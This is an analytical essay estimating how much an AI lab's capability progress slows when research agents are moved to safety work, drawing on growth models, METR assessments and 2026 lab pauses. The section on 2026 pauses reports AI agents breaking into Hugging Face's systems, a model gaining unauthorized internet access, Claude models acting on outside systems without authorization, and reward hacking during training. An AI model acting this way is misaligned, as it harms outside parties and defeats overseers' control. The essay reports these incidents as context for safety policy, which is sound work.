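The best example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The transformer's advantage therefore grew as training runs got larger, even without further discoveries.

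Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that came from the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale, and computing budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold each year, so much of the apparently steady invention may have been the result of rising spending on chips.

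This could reduce r substantially for a laboratory that cannot expand. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, but Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, which is at most 6.6 doublings. If the same research effort had produced only those 6.6 doublings, any estimate of r based on the 22,000-fold gain would fall by more than half, so an r of 1.4 would become at most 0.65.

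A frontier laboratory that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them, and an invention like the transformer would immediately deliver its full benefit at that scale. The laboratory would lose the further gains that come from larger training runs. Forethought had already raised a more serious worry, that each increase in computing power may have given researchers a new set of easy improvements to find. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips would have to keep searching a set from which many of the easy improvements had already been taken.

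Cunningham and colleagues accept that past gains depended on scale, but suggest that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected computing power to grow, and might look for other kinds if it stopped growing. There is some evidence that small models can still improve a lot. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The transformer already existed in 2019, so this gain is hard to reconcile with the small gains in Gundlach's experiments, unless much of it came after 2023 or from changes those experiments did not cover, such as better training data.

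Some experiments can be small even when an algorithm's advantage depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A laboratory could look for the same pattern in small experiments and use only the most promising algorithms in large ones. However, the 77-fold figure and the 88 percent share both rely on extending trends from these tiny models to training runs many times larger.

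Moving agents to safety sets a laboratory back less if some of its software efficiency gains come from larger training runs, provided its new chips keep arriving on schedule. The laboratory can apply its existing algorithms to those chips on the same date whether or not some of its agents have spent three months on safety. Only the improvements those agents would have discovered arrive late. If software efficiency triples each year but half of that growth (in log terms) comes from larger training runs, losing 27 days of research opens a gap of about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent if all the growth came from research.

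### How much speed a larger team adds

The table applies the growth model's formula for the lag to a three-month diversion, at several values of the parallel-work exponent λ.

| λ | Speed lost if half the agents leave | Lag | Speed lost if a tenth leave | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 12 days | 2% | 2 days |
| 0.39 (chess) | 24% | 22 days | 4% | 4 days |
| 0.5 | 29% | 27 days | 5% | 5 days |
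| 1 | 50% | 46 days | 10% | 9 days |

The chess estimate of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, is the most precise figure available for software. It measures how progress responded to more testing, which needs computing power as well as people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding researchers. The estimates for other kinds of software are too imprecise to be useful. For computer vision, the median is 1.4, with an interval from 0.3 to 6. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, which is hard to believe once a field has many thousands of them. This suggests that one average growth rate can help to estimate the ratio of λ to β but is little help in estimating either one alone. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of studies from many fields that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers.

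As in Forethought's simulation, the exponent for agents alone is λ times labour's share of the effort. If λ is 0.5 and labour's share is one-third, the exponent is about 0.17. Moving half the agents to safety for three months, while leaving the experiment chips in place, then slows the laboratory by 11 percent, a loss of about 10 days.

A low λ also increases what a small safety team can do, assuming that extra agents add as little to safety research as to capability research. Suppose a laboratory with no agents on safety moves a tenth of its agents there. At a λ of 0.2, the safety project runs at 63 percent of the speed it would reach with all the laboratory's agents, while capability work slows by 2 percent. At a λ of 1, the safety project runs at 10 percent of that speed, and capability work slows by 10 percent. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to divide the agents between the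 two kinds of work and not to expect much from moving nearly all of them to safety.

### A limit on useful agents

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use at any given moment. If so, λ can't be constant, because a constant λ implies that a laboratory can reach any speed by adding enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that hires any number of today's engineers. It would not double its productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

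AI research is limited partly by steps that have to happen in order. Calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not make a single run arbitrarily short. Coordination also limits the number of useful agents, since a million agents help only if they pursue different ideas, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that raise this limit, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the limit also has to rise fast enough. If the limit keeps up with the number of agents, the usual prediction holds. If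 it rises more slowly, the explosion comes later, or automation speeds up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Agents may be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and results, so Trammell expects that replacing people with agents could raise the limit a lot in one step. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

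If a laboratory has already reached the limit, it can move its surplus agents to safety without slowing its progress. For example, if it runs a million agents but can use only 600,000 for capability work, it could move the other 400,000. If it moved 500,000, and λ was 0.5 when the number of agents was below the limit, it would lose about 9 percent of its speed, or 8 days over three months. Agents whose job is to improve coordination would be an exception, because moving them could keep the limit from rising and make every remaining agent less useful.

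Nobody knows where this limit lies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. He thinks it mattered less in the past, when a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more, so historical data may be of little use in estimating it. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Keeping the time short would help separate the effect of agents getting in each other's way from that of ideas becoming harder to find, since the two are mixed together in long historical records.

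## Measurements inside laboratories and surveys of researchers

Historical data mostly cover research done by people, so they can't show how much today's agents speed up the work on their successors. Only the laboratories that use the agents can measure that. They have published some figures since early 2026, and Anthropic has let an outside group examine more. Most of these figures suggest that the feedback is growing but is probably still too weak to sustain itself.

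### What one more ECI point has to add

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd counts 37 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all get nearly everything right, but a combined index can keep rising.

Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which in their model requires three elasticities to multiply to more than 1. They have rough values for two of them and solve for the third:

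- The return to research is about 1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort, counting staff and chips, has also roughly tripled.
- Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each log unit of software efficiency, the same conversion as in the growth-model examples.
- The unknown is how much one more ECI point adds to research effort. For the product to exceed 1, it must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

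Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if the switch made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate what each point has added by starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold *uplift*, the factor by which AI help raises their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives the loop roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required about a twelvefold uplift.

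The result is sensitive to the first step, the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold a year for the pretraining of frontier models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. With the same fourfold uplift and growth in effort, the low estimate gives a loop strength of 0.5 and the high one gives 1.2, at which the loop would already be self-sustaining.

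### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

In a March 2026 poll, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true uplift to have been somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the definition or their own biases. Developers have overestimated their uplift before, and one influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

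METR (2026) raised similar objections to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it measures people's output, and research also needs experiments. If labour has one-third of the weight in research effort, as in the earlier example of a laboratory's budget, a fourfold uplift raises total effort by only about 60 percent. The return is then 3 percent per point, and the loop's strength is about 0.2. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the return per point is even lower.

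But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the return would now be 17 percent, just above the threshold.

### What agents achieve on tasks with a clear score

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, in which it must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the comparison between models is more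 informative than the 52-fold figure itself.

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun tests agents on a problem with little room left for improvement. In this public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as they can. Since May 2024 they have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR measures an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which agents and people get the same improvement for their money. The agent is cheaper than people only below that budget.

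The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's calculation that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR based this on interviews with two leading contributors and a model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six models work alone from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of some older models were noise. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with roughly $250,000 worth of human work on the contest.

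The gains on these two similar tasks, 52-fold and 1.5 percent, differ partly because the models differ, but presumably mainly because volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements to NanoGPT. Experts have also worked for years on the code that trains frontier models, so it may be closer to the NanoGPT case. METR's experiment left out the strongest models available when METR published it, and it did not test people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use agents.

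Anthropic has also tested models' judgement. It selected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choices 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

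### How much of the work agents do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra output is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Moving the agents that do such work to safety research would barely slow the next model, even though their output adds to measured uplift.

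Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an index of automation. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index does not show how much progress depends on that 26 percent, because a laboratory may hand over its easiest work first.

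OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

In July, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1 percent at the start. The increase shows how much OpenAI values these agents, but Cunningham and colleagues assume that the agents' share of research spending is low. They also point out that such growth raises research effort. If software progress doesn't speed up to match, the estimated return to research falls.

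### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's risk reports and system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, also estimate how much its overall progress has sped up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below 2 and it considered more than 2 plausible. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the later system cards gave a factor of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

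The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, analyzing internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

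METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

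METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

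Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He agrees with many of the conclusions, accepts that the redactions make them harder to check, and says it is hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

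METR also found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

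### What a doubled pace means for a diversion made now

If growth in training compute did not speed up, software progress must have sped up by more than the index did. For example, if software efficiency tripled each year before October 2025 and training compute grew 4.5-fold, which is within the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the total grew by 1.1 plus 1.5, or 2.6, log units a year. Doubling that to 5.2 with compute growing as before requires 3.7 log units from software, a 40-fold improvement each year. The table applies this calculation to METR's range and gives the gap from a 27-day lag.

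| Overall pace compared with before | Software improves each year by | Gap from a 27-day lag | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 1.08 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 6.5-fold | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40-fold | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 550-fold | 1.59 | 3.0 |

If METR's central estimate is right and the index reflects real capability, the same lag now produces a gap in ECI points more than three times as large as it did at the earlier pace, though still less than two points.

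The pace of progress can double without the acceleration sustaining itself. If the loop has a strength F below 1, each gain leads to a further gain F times as large, and so on, until progress settles at 1/(1 − F) times the pace that staff and chips alone would produce. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace and then leaves it there. If AI caused only 80 percent of the doubling, the strength is 0.44. This is close to the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the staff poll. However, the pace may not have settled yet, in which case the loop is stronger than these estimates.

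If the feedback loop has a strength of 0.5, the capability gap caused by moving agents to safety shrinks after they return. With λ = 0.5, a return to research of 1, and no feedback delay, the gap halves about every nine months at the current pace. If the strength were 1.2, the gap would at first double in just under two years. A company deciding today therefore has reason to expect a small gap that shrinks, but a moderate increase in the loop's strength could change that within a few model generations.

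There is also some evidence that generations are getting shorter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each model helped to build the next, rather than being developed alongside it, half a year may be too long an estimate of the feedback delay, which limits how fast a gap can widen.

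METR's figures also suggest a rough ceiling on the lag. If AI contributes 80 percent of the added speed, Anthropic without AI would progress at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice that pace, or 60 percent of its current speed. Three months without AI help would then put it about 36 days behind in overall capability. Moving half the agents should cause less than half of that lag, provided the least useful ones go first. The ceiling could be too low, because the old pace already included some AI help and because people who have stopped writing code, including one Anthropic employee who had written none for about five months, may not return immediately to their old way of working.

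### What researchers and forecasters expect

Estimates from outside Anthropic are mostly lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At Anthropic, informal polls in October gave an average of about 12 times for the newest internal model, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newest model scored less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5, this doubling would exceed the threshold of 15 percent per point. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

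In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute (training compute times software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. METR's estimate for Anthropic has since reached a factor of 2, with a range that includes 3. The 8 percent forecast now looks low, although one company's index is a different measure from the one in the forecast. Thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

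For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what they expected and why. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, and some interviewees pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate for their investors.

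The interviews are also relevant to how much capability progress a laboratory would lose by moving agents to safety. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of them. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and most of those expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was recognizing which ideas are good. If these researchers are right, moving agents to safety would mostly leave capability work with less labor for carrying out ideas, and a laboratory short of chips or judgement has less use for that labor. The sample was not random, and the interviews predate the agents that METR found speeding up Anthropic's work. One interviewee had named a tenfold uplift as a milestone to watch for, and Anthropic's staff claimed more than that about a year later.

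### Why average uplift doesn't give the cost of moving some agents

Uplift compares a laboratory that has all its agents with one that has none. A diversion removes only some of them, and the loss depends on what those particular agents were adding. Three laboratories can have the same fourfold uplift and lose very different amounts when half their agents leave for three months:

| How agents contribute | Output with all agents | Output with half | Lag |
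|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent adds the same amount | 4 | 2.5 | 34 days |
| Each additional agent adds less than the last | 4 | 3.6 | 9 days |
| More than half the agents are surplus | 4 | 4 | none |

(Output is 1 without any agents. The second row assumes 10,000 agents and output that rises with their number to the power of 0.15.)

Estimates differ even on the effect of a uniform change in researchers' speed. Anthropic has estimated that overall progress would double only with an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If progress depends on researchers' speed through a power law, halving that speed for three months would delay progress by 11 days on Anthropic's estimate and 24 days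 on Redwood's.

To measure the loss directly, a laboratory would have to vary the number of agents and keep everything else fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomized amounts of research labour and experiment compute, and using AI labour to make the test cheaper. They also suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would cost almost nothing but has the same weakness as the uplift polls.

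To study a diversion, the laboratory could randomly assign projects to keep all, 90 percent or half of their agents. Some of the reduced projects would keep their experiment chips and others would lose a matching share, to separate the effect of losing agents from that of losing chips. The laboratory would score each project on targets set beforehand, and keep scoring after the agents returned to see whether the lag stayed the same. It could not use the 2026 pauses for this comparison, because safety incidents determined when they happened.

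The main difficulty is that projects share code and discoveries. A project with half its agents would still benefit from the work of fully staffed ones, so the experiment would underestimate what the laboratory would lose if every project gave up half its agents. Varying the share of agents moved to safety across the whole laboratory from month to month would avoid this, but it would take many months, and the models would change during that time.

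## What the pauses and reallocations of 2026 show

No laboratory has published an experiment in which it moved a set share of its agents to safety work and measured what it lost. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their research for days or weeks, and Anthropic also moved staff to security and safeguards. None of these events was exactly that kind of reallocation, but their lengths give a rough idea of how much capability a laboratory loses in a short interruption.

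### What OpenAI stopped

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reported that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for either.

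The halt covered only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing when the company announced the halt on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned RL run paused longer, until 28 August, and was still holding back some small experimental runs four days after that. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run so far.

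The second halt came on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both RL training and internal use of its frontier models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed both on 1 October. Since then it has trained its frontier models without live internet access.

During this halt OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits users set. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited seven weeks for a replacement. The delay to research may have been much shorter, because a laboratory can use a model internally without selling it.

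Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. So OpenAI improved on its best public model within 11 weeks, despite the second halt and the abandoned release. Nobody outside the company can tell how much better the new model would have been without them.

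### What Anthropic stopped and whom it moved

Anthropic's interruptions began before the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several:

- In February, the company discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks.
- In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them.
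- From early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining or RL for a time to work on safeguards and security.
- After Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations, it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August.

Most teams had finished their security work by early summer, so the staff moves were not a response to the incidents, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) could give that impression by reporting them together with the summer pauses. Moving the 150 engineers mainly delayed products, since product teams stopped developing most new features. Only the researchers who left pretraining and RL were a direct loss to the next model, and Anthropic does not say how many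 there were.

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November affects the next model much more directly, postponing pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from RL, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

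Anthropic could afford to delay training its latest model. It had listed on the stock market 11 days earlier and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore weak evidence about whether a laboratory could slow down just before it needs new money.

In both of its staff moves, Anthropic made people's return depend on more than the date. In the spring, each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work, and Anthropic is prepared to extend the winter delay if it isn't ready in January. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this approach after OpenAI's August announcement, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that laboratories should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard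 rather than a fixed delay. But a laboratory that follows this advice doesn't know in advance how large its lag will be.

### Two weeks without the newest model

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that applies directly to AI research agents. For the first 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, nobody may use that model for research on more powerful ones. Safety research is exempt, as The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports. Of the 2026 measures, this rule comes closest to moving agents from capability research to safety.

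The lag should be small, because older models can continue the capability work. If the new model would make research 20 percent faster, a laboratory that uses the old one for 14 days loses about 2.3 days of progress. With four new models a year, the loss is about nine days a year. The rule also adds two weeks to the feedback delay, which lengthens a six-month delay by 8 percent and a three-month delay by 15 percent. It would therefore slow self-improvement most at a laboratory whose model generations had become very short.

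### From weeks to ECI points

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year. The table is based on a rate of 15 points a year and the assumption that each interruption stopped all progress at the laboratory.

| Interruption | Length | Loss in ECI points |
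|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's discarded training, February | 3 days | 0.1 |
| Anthropic's freeze on environment changes, April | about a month | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's RL halt, summer | 2 weeks | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's second halt, September | 11 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November | at least 6 weeks | at least 1.7 |

Most of these figures are probably too high, since other research continued each time. The April figure is the least realistic, because Anthropic froze changes to the environments but continued its research. A halt could delay progress by more than its own length only if restarting the work took extra time or the laboratory missed a fixed deadline.

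The median model to reach first place on the index has stayed there for about seven weeks. The frontier rises by about 2 points in that time, so a loss of 0.6 points is less than a third of the usual gap between successive leaders. If a laboratory released a typical leading model two weeks late and its rivals kept to their schedules, the model would lead for five weeks instead of seven. A six-week delay would cut that to one week.

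A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models does. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. At the recent pace, a three-month lead equals about 4 ECI points, and a lead of six to 12 months equals about 7 to 15. A two-week halt uses up roughly a sixth of a three-month lead and a six-week delay about half, but neither would let a rival six months behind catch up.

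These comparisons use the pace of the whole field. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR's central estimate suggests, each week sets Anthropic back by more points than the table shows.

### Why the pauses don't measure a diversion

During a halt in RL training, people and agents can keep developing ideas and fixing code, and the next run can start with those improvements. Diverting agents from capability research leaves the training runs going but puts fewer new ideas into them. OpenAI's September halt was closer to a diversion than its summer halt, because it also stopped internal use of frontier models.

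METR's figures imply that Anthropic would work at about 60 percent of its current speed without AI help. If the same were true of OpenAI, it would lose about 4 days of progress by going without that help for 11 days, provided nothing else stopped. If the training halt stopped everything, it would lose the full 11 days. This puts the September loss at 0.2 to 0.5 ECI points. Even the upper end is half the step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, so the loss would be hard to detect with the index.

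Comparing OpenAI with its main rival doesn't help much either, because Anthropic paused some of its own RL environments in the same summer. If one laboratory loses 14 days and the other loses 10, the gap between them changes by only 4 days, even though both are behind where they would have been. A laboratory that cares only about its rank may therefore lose little from a pause, though it would have lost more if its rival had carried on.

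The effect also appears late in public releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing its halt, and the model had already been through most of its training. The large run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. Any capability lost by holding back that run would show up in those versions, mixed with the effects of the September halt and the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

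Laboratories tend to pause when their models have become capable enough to cause trouble, which is also when progress is likely to be fast. Simply comparing the months before and after a pause can therefore make the pause look harmless. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled over a year that included the April freeze, the staff moves and the summer pauses, but the acceleration might have been greater without those interruptions.

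### Pledges and actual assignments

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* recounts. That month, Fortune cited unnamed people familiar with the team who said the team had never received the promised share and OpenAI had repeatedly rejected its requests for much smaller amounts.

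Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, growth would have weakened it, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power the company had in 2023. That computing power has since grown by roughly 1.3 natural log units a year, or about 50-fold in three years, so a fifth of the 2023 stock is only about 0.4 percent of the 2026 stock. A lasting commitment has to be a share of the computing power the laboratory has at any given time, or growth will make it negligible.

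Monitoring now takes far more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitors, which are AI systems, use roughly 20 percent as much as the work they watch. On a fixed supply of chips, that would leave about a sixth fewer agents for research if OpenAI monitored all of them. The lag would grow by 32 days a year at λ = 0.5, but by only 11 days with an exponent of 0.17, the earlier estimate for agents whose experiment chips stay where they are. Monitoring could therefore delay OpenAI as much in a year as its two-week halt did, or more, without being reported as a pause.

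Laboratories have also given safety tasks to agents, mostly for short projects. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, the Claude agents that studied how weak models can supervise strong ones, worked for 800 hours in total. A laboratory with 10,000 agents has that much agent time every five minutes. During its September halt, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments, and they found weaknesses that it repaired before resuming training. The agents did not find other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that METR and Redwood Research had discovered in an earlier review, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

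Success is fairly easy to check in these examples, unlike in some alignment problems. But even routine security work can take a lot of labour. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and agents are well suited to that kind of search.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed that developers reallocate resources to safety once AI passes a set threshold. Such a rule takes nothing from capabilities research until then, and it commits developers before they are tempted to avoid the sacrifice. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when AI has passed the threshold, and METR has already questioned Anthropic's judgement about its own early warning threshold.

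In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to reach that level. It expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If a rule had tied the allocation of research agents to this rating, OpenAI would also have had to start moving agents to safety that month. Amodei's November essay proposes a stricter kind of threshold, at which regulators would block a model's training or deployment unless its safety and security had improved to match.

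### When a standing share pays for itself

Pauses also take time, so a laboratory can compare a permanent safety share with the interruptions it might prevent. At λ = 0.5, keeping 7.5 percent of the agents on safety leaves the laboratory at 96.2 percent of its normal speed. It loses 14 days a year, the same as if all its work stopped for two weeks. If the permanent share prevents one such halt every year, the laboratory loses no time overall and still gets the rest of the safety research.

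The table gives the largest share that breaks even for other halts and other exponents.

| Halt prevented each year | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Exponent of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| 14 days | 4% | 7.5% | 21% |
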